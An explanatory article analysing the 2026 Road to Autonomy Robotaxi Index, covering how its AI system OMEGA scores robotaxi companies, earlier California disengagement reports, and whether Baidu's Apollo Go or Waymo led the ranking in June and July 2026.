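# The Road to Autonomy Robotaxi Index and its ranking of Baidu's Apollo Go above Waymo

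## What a robotaxi service is and how companies were ranked before 2026

*Regulating Robotaxis*, an article in the Southern California Law Review, defines robotaxis as vehicles that have no human driver and that paying customers can call on demand. Software drives the car, and members of the public usually hail it through an app. Companies have so far run robotaxis only in their own fleets, in certain cities and often only in parts of those cities.

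In June 2026 the research firm Autnmy AI began scoring robotaxi companies in its Road to Autonomy Robotaxi Index. Six of the companies on its list entered the business in different ways. Apollo Go is the robotaxi service of Baidu, the Chinese search-engine company. Waymo grew out of Google's self-driving car project and leads the market in the United States. Pony.ai, a developer from Guangzhou in southern China, tested in California for years before it moved its operations out of the state. WeRide, also from Guangzhou, moved its road testing from California to China. Tesla, the American electric carmaker, sells driver-assistance software to private owners and also runs a robotaxi service. Verne, from Croatia, is the only European company of the six.

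### Level 4, safety operators and remote help

The standards body SAE International defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. *Levels of Automation*, from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, summarizes them. At Level 2, the software steers and controls speed, but the driver remains responsible throughout. At Level 3, the software does all the driving while a person stays ready to take over on request. At Level 4, the software is fully responsible for driving within a limited service area and needs no human to take over. At Level 5, it can drive anywhere, in any conditions. Robotaxi companies aim for Level 4.

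When something breaks, a Level 3 system alerts a person, who has to resume driving, while a Level 4 system must bring the car to a stable stop by itself. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard that defines the levels, gives the example of a car in a city centre that suffers a system failure, switches on its hazard lights, pulls over to the shoulder, parks and summons help. A stop in the middle of the lane can also satisfy the standard, so a stalled robotaxi that blocks a street may still comply.

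Every Level 4 system has an operating area, the streets and conditions in which it is allowed and able to work. Engineers call the conditions a system is built to handle its "operational design domain", which includes weather, time of day and type of road as well as geography. One example in the SAE standard is a vehicle that works only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. A reader can therefore learn little from the level about how much a service can do.

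A Level 4 label also does not show whether a car has a safety operator, a person in the vehicle whose job is to take control if the software errs. Many companies begin with one. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a draft of the state's testing rules, requires such a person to sit in the driver's seat, watch the road and be able to take over immediately. Under the same draft, the presence of someone monitoring the system does not affect whether the car counts as autonomous, so two companies can both describe their cars as Level 4 when only one has staff behind the wheel. Driverless operation means driving with no safety operator or observer in the vehicle, which the makers of the 2026 index call "unsupervised". It is much stronger evidence of ability, because an operator on board may have contributed to a smooth ride.

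A driverless ride may still involve people elsewhere. In remote assistance, staff outside the vehicle advise or direct it when it is stuck or its software cannot determine what to do. In SAE International's example, a car stops for an object in its lane, and a remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, recognises an empty bag and instructs the system to proceed. The software then drives on. In remote driving, a person steers, brakes and accelerates from a distance in real time, and the standard does not treat this as automation.

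Companies differ in how much control they give remote staff. Waymo says in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its remote staff do not watch the cars continuously but answer requests from the software, which can use or reject their advice. About 70 of them are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. One US-based team, which handles crashes and other incidents, can also move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour, according to the office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

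Markey's office asked seven American operators, including Waymo and Tesla, how often remote staff step in, and all seven refused to say. Waymo's staffing limits how many cars can receive help at once, but it doesn't show how often a typical car needs help. Advice can matter a good deal even when nobody is steering the car remotely. The office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

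### What companies count

Companies mostly keep their rate of human help secret, so outsiders compare them by size. The simplest measure is fleet size, the number of vehicles a company has. It can be well above the number that carry passengers on a given day, because some registered cars are used for testing and others are parked in a depot. In 2019, for example, Waymo tested 153 cars in California, according to TechNode, while its pilot taxi service operated in and around Phoenix, Arizona.

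Paid rides are trips for which a customer pays a fare. Companies often publish a total for "rides" instead, which may include free trips and trips with a safety operator. On public roads, companies usually start by driving with a safety driver, then serve a closed pool of users, and then open the service to everyone, according to *Automated Ride Hailing* (Young, Duvall and Lott, 2025), a presentation from a US national laboratory. A running total can include trips from all three stages. In California, a company needs a deployment permit, the state's licence for commercial service, before it may charge passengers, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Whether a ride was paid is therefore more informative there than elsewhere.

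In distance figures, "driverless" miles exclude those driven with a safety operator, whereas "autonomous" or "test" miles usually include them. Companies with testing permits in California covered more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, and by the Assembly's figures fewer than half, 4.192 million, were driverless. Driverless miles can also include trips without passengers. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, of which 32.3 million were with passengers. Some empty driving is unavoidable because cars have to reach their next customer and return to base, but a company can also raise its mileage without serving more people.

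A count of cities leaves out even more. Young and colleagues separate American cities with a running service from those where a company is testing or has only announced a plan, a distinction that press releases can easily blur. A count also gives the same weight to a service in one district as to one across a whole metropolitan region. Operating area, in square miles or square kilometres, partly corrects for this, but services covering equal areas may differ in whether the cars run at night, in heavy rain or on motorways, and in how long passengers wait.

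### California's disengagement reports

Before 2026, the closest thing to a ranking of autonomous vehicle companies came from reports to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had not set out to rank them. From 2014, California required companies testing autonomous vehicles on its public roads to report each year how many miles they drove in autonomous mode and how many disengagements they had. A disengagement was a switch out of autonomous mode, either because the technology failed or because safety required the test driver to take over. Dividing miles by disengagements gave a single number for each company, and a higher number looked better.

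The press soon used the reports to rank companies. *Who Is Winning the Race to Build Self-Driving Cars?* (Korosec, 2017) put Waymo in the lead, citing nearly 636,000 test miles in 2016 and a fall in disengagements from 341 to 124 in one year. Korosec also found the filings "wildly inconsistent", with some companies sending two pages and Waymo more than 34. Waymo willingly publicised its results at the time, and in early 2019 it published a blog post on its improvement from 5,600 to 11,000 miles per disengagement (Robohub, *What do California disengagement reports tell us?*, 2019).

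In February 2020, the DMV released the reports for 2019, and Baidu became the first Chinese company to take the top place. The table gives the figures for Baidu, Waymo, WeRide and Cruise, which was then General Motors' self-driving company. The Cruise figures come from VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports*, and the others come from TechNode.

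| Company | Test miles in California | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 108,300 | 6 | 18,050 |
| Waymo | 1.45 million | about 110 | 13,219 |
| Cruise | 831,040 | 68 | about 12,200 |
| WeRide | 5,917 | about 39 | 152 |

Baidu had used four cars, and its lead rested on only six takeovers in a year, so few that chance plays a large part. Three more would have lowered its figure to about 12,000 miles per takeover and put it behind both Waymo and Cruise. The same number added to Waymo's total would have made almost no difference. Suppose that Baidu's cars really needed a takeover as often as Waymo's, once every 13,219 miles. The expected number over Baidu's 108,300 miles would then be 8.2, and if takeovers occur at random and independently (a Poisson distribution), the probability of seeing six or fewer is about 29 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval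 for Baidu's true figure runs from roughly 8,300 to 49,000 miles per takeover, and Waymo's result lies well inside it.

Baidu's figure was also open to doubt because it had improved about 88-fold in a year, from 4.86 disengagements per 1,000 miles, or one every 206 miles. That change was too large to be due to chance. Baidu attributed it to a rapid expansion of its testing over three years, and its software may well have become much better. But easier routes or reporting fewer kinds of takeovers would also have improved the figure, and outsiders had no good way to tell from the reports how much each of these contributed. TechNode noted that companies did not have to disclose where they tested, which could be anywhere from downtown traffic to empty highways.

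The definition also left room for judgement. A careful test driver who takes over early adds to the count of disengagements, even if the software would have coped. A company can lower its count by telling drivers to wait, but this may make testing more dangerous. Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov wrote in 2017 that his company set its thresholds for disengagements conservatively to learn from each one. This would have made its figures look worse than those of a less cautious rival with the same software.

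Finally, the reports covered only a part of what the companies did. They excluded simulation and all driving outside California. WeRide's poor result came from fewer than 6,000 miles, at a time when its fleet of more than 100 cars in China had driven about 683,000. Waymo, too, pointed out that most of its real-world driving took place outside the state. Comparison across borders raised a further difficulty. Chinese authorities made companies pass evaluations on a test track before they could drive on public roads and American ones did not, as the analyst Sam Abuelsamid explained in the South China Morning Post's *Did Baidu really do better than Google's Waymo in California's self-driving report?*

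Some Chinese media nevertheless celebrated, and one news site described the disengagement rate as one of the best measures of how advanced a company was. Almost everyone directly involved disagreed. Waymo wrote that the metric gave no relevant insight into its technology. This objection would be more persuasive if Waymo had made it while in first place, but it is not wrong because of its timing. Kyle Vogt, the founder of Cruise, had already said that the metric did not show whether a car was ready for commercial use. A DMV spokesman said that the reports "are not intended to compare one company with another", according to Claims Journal (2020). Baidu, which had the most to gain, told TechNode that comparison between companies was "not that meaningful".

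The order changed in the reports that the DMV released in February 2021. Waymo and Cruise led with about 29,900 and 28,500 miles per disengagement, according to *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021). The measure remained in use for another five years but became less and less relevant to robotaxis, because companies had to report disengagements only for driving under a testing permit. This excluded the rides that Waymo sold under its deployment permit.

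California adopted new rules on April 28, 2026 and dropped the reports. The California DMV, in its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), explained that they "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they mixed real failures with precautionary and routine interventions. Companies must now report a test driver's takeover only if it follows a malfunction that prevents the software from driving reliably. New requirements also cover hard braking during tests and cases in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it. Companies must report these stoppages, total mileage and crashes for commercial services as well as tests. Some of the requirements take effect in stages, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The new data should give a better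 picture of Waymo's service in San Francisco or Los Angeles than the old reports did, but the rules apply only in California and provide no comparable figures for robotaxis in Wuhan, Beijing or Zagreb.

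## How the index turns public information into a score

The Road to Autonomy Robotaxi Index compares companies across countries, whereas California's disengagement reports covered a single state. It relies mainly on information that the companies and public authorities have already published. Autnmy AI, founded by Grayson Brulte and former Cruise executive Rob Grant, launched the index on June 17, 2026, along with three others that rank autonomous truck operators, delivery robots and companies that license self-driving software. Brulte said on his podcast, *The Road to Autonomy*, that the four indexes cover 38 companies.

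### Autnmy AI and its business

The Road to Autonomy is also the name of a weekly newsletter, and Autnmy AI owns both. Grant has held senior posts at the truck developer Aurora, the ride-hailing company Lyft and Cruise, according to the firm's sales page, *Autonomy Economy Market Intelligence*.

Autnmy AI sells research and advice. The Road to Autonomy's *The Robotaxi Land Grab*, a newsletter issue from late 2025, offered investors and companies single briefings, quarterly subscriptions and tailored advice. In July 2026, *Tesla Unsupervised Robotaxi Miami Field Report* announced the opening of data feeds from OMEGA, the AI system behind the index, on the business-data platforms Snowflake and Databricks. A month later, *Friends Today, Competitors Tomorrow* promised access to OMEGA itself from the autumn. The public ranking advertises these products. This gives Autnmy AI a reason to get the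 numbers right, since investors are likely to check them, but it also gains from a ranking that makes news.

The firm names its sponsors. Koop, which insures robotics and autonomous vehicle companies, sponsored the newsletter in 2025, and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG presents one of the podcasts. Neither company runs robotaxis. The Road to Autonomy's *AUTONOMY LEADERBOARD* (2025) carried a sponsored notice for the Council for Economic Resilience, an advocacy group that promotes automation. Autnmy AI credits the same group on its sales page with OMEGA's tracking of regulation. The firm does not name its clients in these publications, so readers cannot tell whether any ranked company pays it for advice. Nothing in them suggests that a client has influenced a score.

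Both founders have ties to the industry. In April 2024 Brulte's newsletter ranked Cruise third among autonomous vehicle developers and praised it for bringing Grant back as head of government affairs. Cruise has since given up robotaxis, so this does not directly affect the 2026 scores. Brulte also hosts a podcast for SAE International, and in SAE's *Advancing the Path to Full Autonomy* (2025) he interviewed an executive of Mobileye, a supplier that now plans its own robotaxi service. Such contacts are normal for a trade commentator and probably help him understand the companies.

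The newsletter also takes sides on policy. The issue after the launch, The Road to Autonomy's *The Great Butter War Comes for Autonomy* (2026), attacked a bill to license robotaxis in Washington, D.C. It blamed the bill's high fees on lobbying, apparently by an established company already testing in the city, and objected that Tesla owners could not use driverless software there. In *The Thriller in the Big D*, the firm called the data reporting in California's revised rules excessive, even though its own index depends on public data.

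### Earlier rankings under the same name

Brulte presented his first rankings as opinion. The Road to Autonomy's *Special Edition* (2024) introduced a quarterly "Autonomy Leaderboard" in April 2024, with Waymo first, followed by Amazon's Zoox, Cruise, the British developer Wayve and Hyundai's Motional. Cruise was then testing only with drivers on board, but it made the list because, in the newsletter's view, it still had the technology.

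In the July 2025 update, Waymo stayed first and Tesla entered in second place, weeks after starting its service in Austin, Texas. The Road to Autonomy justified Tesla's ranking partly by the company's plans to expand. Avride, another developer, joined the list after the newsletter's staff took a driverless ride in one of its cars. By then, The Road to Autonomy explained its method only to clients.

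Neither the 2024 ranking nor the 2025 update named a Chinese robotaxi company, but Chinese companies took three of the top five places in June 2026. The July 2025 update had not compared these three with Tesla, so the rankings don't show that they all overtook it within a year. A wider field and a new method account for at least part of the change. In August 2026, the firm wrote in The Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* (2026) that it expected very few companies to be able to compete with Waymo and Tesla at scale, although Tesla had ranked only fifth in its index in early July. The ranking and the forecast are compatible if the index measures present business and the newsletter's forecast is for several years ahead.

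An older product with almost the same name, The Road to Autonomy Index, causes more confusion. It tracked the stock prices of companies involved in autonomous driving, including Waymo's parent Alphabet and Zoox's parent Amazon. In the week of April 15, 2024, for example, it fell 5.31 percent, while the S&P 500 fell 3.05 percent. S&P Dow Jones Indices calculated it under contract, according to S&P Global's *The Road to Autonomy*, a company profile that predates the 2026 scores.

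An article on the Chinese technology site 36Kr says S&P also calculated the 2026 scores. This is probably a mix-up, because S&P's profile calls the share-index business "The Road to Autonomy Indices", the same name Autnmy AI gave its four new rankings. The firm's launch announcement attributes the scores to OMEGA and does not mention S&P. The two products also require different skills, since a share index follows from prices and a fixed rule, while a score for "scale" or "safety" requires a person or software to judge evidence.

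### What goes into OMEGA

Autnmy AI first collects evidence from only publicly available sources and data that it licenses. It excludes material non-public information, the legal term for inside knowledge that could move a share price. TechCrunch's *A new robotaxi scorecard shows China’s dominance* describes OMEGA as a generative AI platform that searches public databases around the world, including US federal and state reports, filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and stock-exchange data. Grant told TechCrunch that the firm does not scrape websites and pays for some of its data.

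OMEGA then determines how much each document should count. On June 16, 2026, Mobileye announced a robotaxi service for an American city in 2027, with about 100 vehicles at first and about 17,000 within five years. Brulte explains that the scores did not change because the press release named no city and disclosed no permits, and no SEC filing supported it. Giving no credit for such announcements is sensible in an industry with a long record of missed launch dates, but the 2025 leaderboard did give Tesla credit for its plans.

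A system of this kind can also find things that people overlook, since few analysts read several countries' public company registers every day. Before the press reported in July 2026 that Waymo and Uber would end their partnership, OMEGA had found that Waymo was setting up companies in Germany, France, Spain and the Netherlands, according to The Road to Autonomy's *Uber Is the Elizabeth Taylor of the Autonomy Economy* (2026).

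The claim to use only public and licensed data seems to conflict with the firm's earlier marketing. On its sales page, which predates the launch, AUTNMY AI promised intelligence from more than 365 consultations with chief executives and government leaders, and described decision-makers in its network as "primary data contributors". The page also mentions more than 300 podcast episodes, which are public. The firm may use the private conversations only in paid research, or it may have changed its policy before June. If the conversations do feed into the index, executives of ranked companies could supply part of the evidence OMEGA uses to score them.

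### Six factors and one total

OMEGA scores each company from 0 to 100 on six factors and combines these scores into a composite of at most 100. The factor names vary slightly between published descriptions. The stated aim is to measure commercial viability. Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* reported that the algorithm strongly favours fully autonomous services that earn revenue over demonstrations and pilots with safety drivers.

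| The Road to Autonomy | Axios | TechCrunch | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | Autonomous operations | Operations | 70% for these three |
| Scale | Scale | Scale | |
| Revenue | Revenue | Revenue | |
| Commercial | Commercial partnerships | Commercial partnerships | 30% for these three |
| Manufacturing | Manufacturing | Manufacturing | |
| Safety | Safety transparency | Safety record | |

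The 70 percent comes from Axios, and the 30 percent follows by subtraction. Neither the launch announcement nor the coverage in Axios and TechCrunch gives the six individual weights. Nor do they include a formula, but the natural reading is a weighted sum:

Composite = w₁ × Operations + w₂ × Scale + w₃ × Revenue + w₄ × Commercial + w₅ × Manufacturing + w₆ × Safety

where w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 0.70 and w₄ + w₅ + w₆ = 0.30.

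Suppose a company scores 80 on each of the first three factors and 50 on each of the others. Its composite is 0.70 × 80 + 0.30 × 50, or 71. Ten more points on each of the first three would add 7 to the composite, compared with 3 for the same increase on each of the others. A company with no service could score at most 30, even with excellent partners, a large factory and a perfect safety score.

The missing weights could decide who comes first. Suppose two companies differ only in operations, where A scores 90 and B scores 70, and in revenue, where A scores 70 and B scores 90. A leads by 5 points if operations count for 40 percent and scale and revenue for 15 percent each, but B leads by 5 if the weights for operations and revenue are swapped. Both sets of weights satisfy the 70 percent rule, and a 5-point lead is larger than the 3.3 points that separated Apollo Go from Waymo in early July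 2026.

Outsiders could work out the weights if they had enough scores. The two known sums leave four unknown values, so the six factor scores and composite score for each of four companies would normally be enough to solve for them, apart from rounding errors. Outsiders could then use a fifth company's scores to check whether the index is a weighted sum.

It would be harder to reconstruct how OMEGA turns raw facts into factor scores. In June 2026, according to TechCrunch, Texas had 620 registered autonomous vehicles from Waymo and 69 from Tesla. If Waymo's fleet scores 100 and scores are proportional to fleet size, Tesla gets 11. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling adds the same number of points, Tesla gets 66. If fleet size counted for 20 percent of the total, the choice of scale would change Tesla's composite by 11 points. Both scales are defensible, because the proportional one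 reflects how many passengers a company can serve today and the logarithmic one is closer to how far it has come in building a fleet. Tying the scale to the leader would also lower other companies' scores whenever the leader's fleet grew and theirs did not.

The name of the sixth factor is also ambiguous. It could refer to a company's safety record, meaning its crashes, injuries and dangerous errors, or to how openly the company reports them. Waymo recalled about 3,900 robotaxis in June 2026 after some had driven into construction zones on freeways. The recall would count against Waymo's safety record but might count in favour of its transparency, and Brulte praised the company for acting early.

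Autnmy AI's label, "Safety", fits both readings. Axios, which received the database before publication, uses the more specific term. This slightly favours the transparency reading but doesn't settle the question, so a high score on this factor is not evidence that a company's cars are safe. The effect on the ranking is probably modest. If the last three factors each have a weight of 10 percent, a company would need 33 more points on safety to gain the 3.3 points that separated the top two in July.

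### Updates, reasons and time stamps

OMEGA recalculates the scores every 12 hours, and the snapshots in the newsletter are timed shortly after 6 a.m. or at 6 p.m. UTC. Most of the evidence changes far more slowly. Companies file financial results every quarter, and Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California* relies on state figures that also appear quarterly. A company's business can hardly change much in 12 hours, so a sudden move in its score usually means that OMEGA has processed a new document or interpreted an old one differently. Generative AI can return slightly different answers when given the same text twice, and the launch material does not explain how Autnmy AI keeps this variation out of the scores.

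Each update comes with a short text called "OMEGA's Take", which explains why a score changed. If the text cites a new permit, readers can look for the permit and judge whether it deserves the points. The text is weaker evidence of how the score was calculated, because a language model can write a plausible explanation for a number it reached in another way. A list of the six factor scores before and after each change, with the documents they were based on, would be more useful.

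Autnmy AI also has outside services put a cryptographic time stamp on every update, following an internet standard called RFC 3161. The manual for *uts-server*, a small time-stamping program, describes such a stamp as essentially a signature with a date attached (Carpentier, 2019). The publisher runs the file through a hash function, which produces a short string of characters that changes completely if even one digit in the file changes. The publisher sends the string to a time-stamp authority, which adds the date and time and signs the result. Anyone with the file can later recompute the string and compare it with the signed one. Autnmy AI supplies open-source software for this check.

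A valid stamp proves that the file existed at the stated time. FreeTSA's *Time Stamp Authority* explains that not even the owner can alter a stamped document afterwards, provided that nobody has compromised the authority. Autnmy AI therefore cannot quietly rewrite an old ranking to look as if it had foreseen a company's success or failure. This is an advantage over an ordinary web page, and it will let researchers compare old scores with what happened later. A publisher could still have several different rankings stamped and show only the one that turned out well, although regular publication makes this difficult.

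The stamp does not show that a score is correct. Axios first reported that Waymo provided 250,000 paid trips a week with 1,500 vehicles, then corrected the figures to more than 500,000 trips and 3,500 vehicles. Axios did not explain the error, which may have nothing to do with the index. But OMEGA could just as easily use an outdated number, and the resulting score would still receive a valid stamp.

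### What an AI can miss in public documents

Some of the most important facts, including the rate of remote assistance and many driverless miles, are unpublished, so OMEGA cannot read them. The Road to Autonomy's *Not All Miles Are Created Equal* calls a running count of supervised and unsupervised miles one of the best available measures and urges companies to publish one. Even Tesla, which it holds up as a model, discloses only its supervised miles. The operations factor must therefore rest partly on substitutes such as permits, announcements and the number of cities served.

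Other facts are public but easy to misread. Avride had 317 autonomous vehicles on the Texas register in June, more than four times as many as Tesla. Yet an Avride robotaxi involved in a crash in Dallas that month had a safety operator behind the wheel, while Tesla was running driverless cars in three Texas cities. Zoox had 43 vehicles on the register but could not charge for rides because it was still waiting for a federal exemption. Counting only registrations would put Avride well ahead of Tesla in Texas, so OMEGA has to combine the register with other sources that show whether the cars had safety operators and whether passengers paid.

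Even a correct count of registered cars may be a poor guide to the service on a given day. In early June Tesla extended its driverless service to 245 square miles around Austin while its active fleet there shrank to an estimated 20 to 25 vehicles, according to Brulte's podcast. When Tesla opened in Miami in July, two staff members from The Road to Autonomy took almost a dozen rides in two days. They concluded from the licence plates in the app that only two cars were working on the first day. They also found a couple of dozen more Tesla robotaxis waiting in a parking lot near the airport.

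OMEGA could also make plain errors. Envisioning's *Autonomous mobility* benchmark tested 32 language models on robotaxis, autonomous trucks and transport regulation. The models scored 78 out of 100 on average, and verification scores for nine of the highest-ranked ranged from 70 to 98. OMEGA may do better because it works from selected databases and its makers can correct it, and newer models have come out since the benchmark. But Autnmy AI's sales and launch material does not name the models inside OMEGA or give an error rate.

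### Unequal disclosure in the United States and China

The sources that TechCrunch lists are largely American. A US federal order requires companies to report crashes. Safe Self Drive's *Research Methodology & Trust Center* (2026) uses those reports, together with state reports, as a basis for safety ratings. Texas has its vehicle register, and California publishes passenger mileage. If OMEGA has fewer official records about robotaxis in Wuhan or Beijing, its scores there depend more on company announcements and press coverage, and could be too high or too low.

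A company's score can depend heavily on how OMEGA handles missing data. Suppose a company averages 80 on five factors and has no data on a sixth that counts for 10 percent. If OMEGA enters a zero, the composite is 72. If it assumes a middling 50, the composite is 77, and if it leaves the factor out and rescales the other weights, the composite is 80. Autnmy AI did not state in its announcement which rule applies. Entering a zero would penalise companies from countries with little disclosure, while leaving the factor out would benefit them when bad news stayed hidden.

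The safety factor is especially sensitive to how much information is public. If it measures safety records, American companies may score lower because OMEGA can find every reported crash, recall and blocked street. The newsletter reported within days that a number of Waymo cars had stalled and blocked traffic in San Francisco on July 4, 2026. A similar failure in a Chinese city might get less public coverage. If the factor measures transparency, the same reports should help Waymo and the lack of them should hurt Apollo Go.

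The rule that kept Mobileye's score unchanged requires permits or filings to confirm a company's announcements. Applying it strictly in a country where such documents are hard to find would understate services that exist. But a looser standard for Chinese companies would accept claims about rides and fleets that OMEGA would have rejected from an American company.

American companies are not always more open than Chinese ones. In 2024 Brulte's newsletter called on Alphabet to publish Waymo's quarterly revenue and cost structure, which Alphabet combines with those of its other businesses. Baidu's investors face the same problem with Apollo Go. Pony.ai and WeRide are separately listed and have to report their revenue, so OMEGA may have better evidence on revenue, one of its three most heavily weighted factors, for the companies in third and fourth place than for the top two.

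## How Apollo Go and Waymo changed places in June and July 2026

Axios reported that Waymo ranked first and Apollo Go second when Autnmy AI launched the index on June 17, 2026. TechCrunch reported that Apollo Go was ahead, "just barely", on June 19. Neither article gave the scores.

On June 24, the Chinese technology site 36Kr reported that Waymo was back in front, with 81.2 points to Apollo Go's 78.1. Sina's *中美自动驾驶分野* (2026), a copy of that article posted on June 29, has the same figures. *Veliko priznanje za Rimčev Verne* (Malus, 2026), published in the Croatian business daily Poslovni dnevnik on July 4, gave Apollo Go 81.3 points and Waymo 78.

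| Published in 2026 | Source | First | Second | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 17 | Axios | Waymo | Apollo Go | no figure |
| June 19 | TechCrunch | Apollo Go | Waymo | "just barely" |
| June 24 | 36Kr | Waymo, 81.2 | Apollo Go, 78.1 | 3.1 |
| July 4 | Malus | Apollo Go, 81.3 | Waymo, 78.0 | 3.3 |

Autnmy AI kept publishing the top five in its newsletter, and The Road to Autonomy still carried the rankings in late August. They appear there as images, and the accompanying text does not name the leader, so the newsletter and press coverage do not establish who leads in December 2026. Readers can check the current order in the public index, since an article from July may be out of date.

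### The 16 companies

All four reports have the same companies in third, fourth and fifth place. The scores of the top five moved as follows.

| Company | 36Kr, June 24 | Malus, July 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Go | 78.1 | 81.3 | +3.2 |
| Waymo | 81.2 | 78.0 | −3.2 |
| Pony.ai | 61.8 | 63.4 | +1.6 |
| WeRide | 54.3 | 56.9 | +2.6 |
| Tesla | 42.6 | 42.7 | +0.1 |

According to Malus, the top ten on July 4 also included the American companies Zoox (owned by Amazon), May Mobility, Motional and Avride. Verne was 14th with 17.8 points, below the Chinese carmaker XPeng, the self-driving arm of the Chinese ride-hailing company Didi, and Volkswagen's MOIA America. The American company Tensor Auto and Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN ranked below Verne.

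That makes 15 names, but 36Kr counted 16 companies, including CaoCao, a ride-hailing company owned by the Chinese carmaker Geely. If the list did not change between the two articles, CaoCao held one of the places from sixth to 13th.

### A swing of 6.4 points, or two exchanged names

As reported, the scores went from a Waymo lead of 3.1 points to an Apollo Go lead of 3.3 in ten days, a swing of 6.4 points. But the leader's score rose only from 81.2 to 81.3, and the runner-up's fell only from 78.1 to 78. If 36Kr swapped the two companies' scores, Apollo Go gained just 0.1 points and Waymo lost 0.1.

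If 36Kr swapped the names, the sequence would also be simpler. As reported, the lead changed hands three times in 17 days, but without 36Kr's reading it changed only once, between June 17 and June 19. The 36Kr article also credits Apollo Go with 3,500 cars in 11 Chinese cities, and Axios had given the same two numbers for Waymo. This may be a coincidence, or the writer may have mixed up notes on the two companies.

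If the swing was real, the chance that Apollo Go and Waymo would each finish within 0.1 of the other's old score is about 1 in 730, or (3/81)². This assumes that each score could end up anywhere within four points of where it started, that every tenth of a point was equally likely, and that the two scores moved independently. The result does not prove a mistake, because swapping two names is also a rare error. A swap would also mean that both companies' scores barely changed while Pony.ai's rose by 1.6 points and WeRide's by 2.6.

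The wording of the article makes a simple slip less likely. In the text on Sina, the author describes Waymo as slightly ahead in both the introduction and a subheading, calculates the gap of 3.1 points, offers reasons for Waymo's lead, and warns that the two could change places at any time. If the author misread the ranking, they did so before writing any of this.

A change of 3.2 points in ten days is unremarkable compared with some movements in Autnmy AI's other indexes. In the delivery robot ranking, the Chinese company Neolix gained 11.2 points in one week, according to Sina, and had overtaken Starship Technologies, which was first when Axios saw the data.

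It is also possible that 36Kr used an older copy of the robotaxi ranking, from before Apollo Go took the lead. This is less likely because the delivery ranking in the article was newer than the one Axios saw, but 36Kr could have collected the rankings on different days.

The published text does not settle the matter, but the images may. 36Kr's article includes screenshots, and The Road to Autonomy shows the top five as sealed on June 21. The Road to Autonomy's *Waymo's German Expansion Started Months Before Anyone Noticed* (2026) includes another image, sealed on June 28. The two sealed images are a week apart, however, and the index updates 14 times a week, so a brief Waymo lead could fall between them. Autnmy AI could resolve this by releasing its time-stamped file for June 24. Until then, the only change of lead that does not depend on 36Kr's figures is the one between Axios's reading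 and TechCrunch's.

### Events in the same weeks

Two events around June 19 were likely to help Apollo Go and hurt Waymo. After Waymo's recall, Brulte told CNBC that the company's expansion would be constrained until it had deployed and validated a fix for freeways. In the same week, The Road to Autonomy reported that Baidu had launched a driverless commercial service in Dubai's Jumeirah area. The newsletter does not give an exact launch date, so the launch may have come too late to affect the ranking TechCrunch saw.

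The following week's news was mixed. Uber stopped offering Waymo's cars in Phoenix, which could count against Waymo on commercial partnerships. The Road to Autonomy also described Waymo's new German subsidiary, which had entered the Munich commercial register on June 15 and could count in Waymo's favour. With several events in each direction, a reader could easily find one to explain either a rise or a fall in the score.

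Waymo cars blocked traffic in San Francisco on July 4, but that could not have caused that day's reading, because Malus published at 6 a.m. in Croatia, when it was still the evening of July 3 in California.

The newsletter issues of June 21 and June 28 do not quote the "OMEGA's Take" explanation for either of the top two companies. At launch, Axios attributed Waymo's first place to its momentum in the United States, and the places of the three Chinese companies behind it to their growth abroad. This explains the original order but not why it changed. 36Kr's author credited Waymo with a higher score for general-purpose driving without restrictions. That is not one of the index's six factors, so this was probably the author's own interpretation.

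The firm did describe how its index responded to one news event. On July 24 the Financial Times reported that Waymo planned to operate independently of Uber in Austin and Atlanta from January 2028. Uber's shares fell 4 percent, but the news had no material effect on Waymo's ranking, according to The Road to Autonomy's *In 2 Years and 8 Months, Waymo Outgrew Uber* (2026). An event can therefore matter to investors without changing the ranking. The recall and the Dubai launch may have moved the scores in June, but their timing alone doesn't show that they did.

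The sizes of the changes are another reason for caution. If safety counts for 10 percent of the total, the recall would have had to cut Waymo's safety score by 32 points to explain the 3.2-point fall in its composite score. The recall would not have raised Apollo Go's score unless OMEGA scores companies relative to each other.

### What a lead of 3.3 points is worth

If the composite is a weighted sum, a difference of *d* points on a factor with weight *w* adds *w* × *d* to the gap between two companies. When they differ on only one factor, a gap of 3.3 points requires

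d = 3.3 / w

If this gap came from a single factor, Apollo Go would have to lead by 33 points on one weighted at 10 percent (for example, 85 to 52), 22 points on one weighted at 15 percent, or about 13 points on one weighted at 25 percent. If it led equally on operations, scale and revenue, which together count for 70 percent, a lead of less than 5 points on each would be enough.

A small total gap can also result from large differences that offset each other. If Apollo Go were 20 points ahead on a factor weighted at 25 percent, it would gain 5 points, and if it were 17 behind on one weighted at 10 percent, it would lose 1.7, which again leaves a gap of 3.3. The composite alone does not show whether the two companies are alike or very different.

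Nor do the published scores come with a margin of error. They have one decimal place, but that shows only how Autnmy AI rounds them. Suppose that OMEGA's errors are random and independent, with a standard deviation of *s* points for each company. The standard deviation of the gap is then *s*√2, and a gap of 3.3 points is distinguishable from zero at the usual 95 percent level only if

1.96 × √2 × s < 3.3

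so *s* must be below about 1.2 points. If it is 2 points, and nothing else is known about the two companies, there is a 12 percent chance that Waymo really belongs in front. At 3 points the chance is 22 percent.

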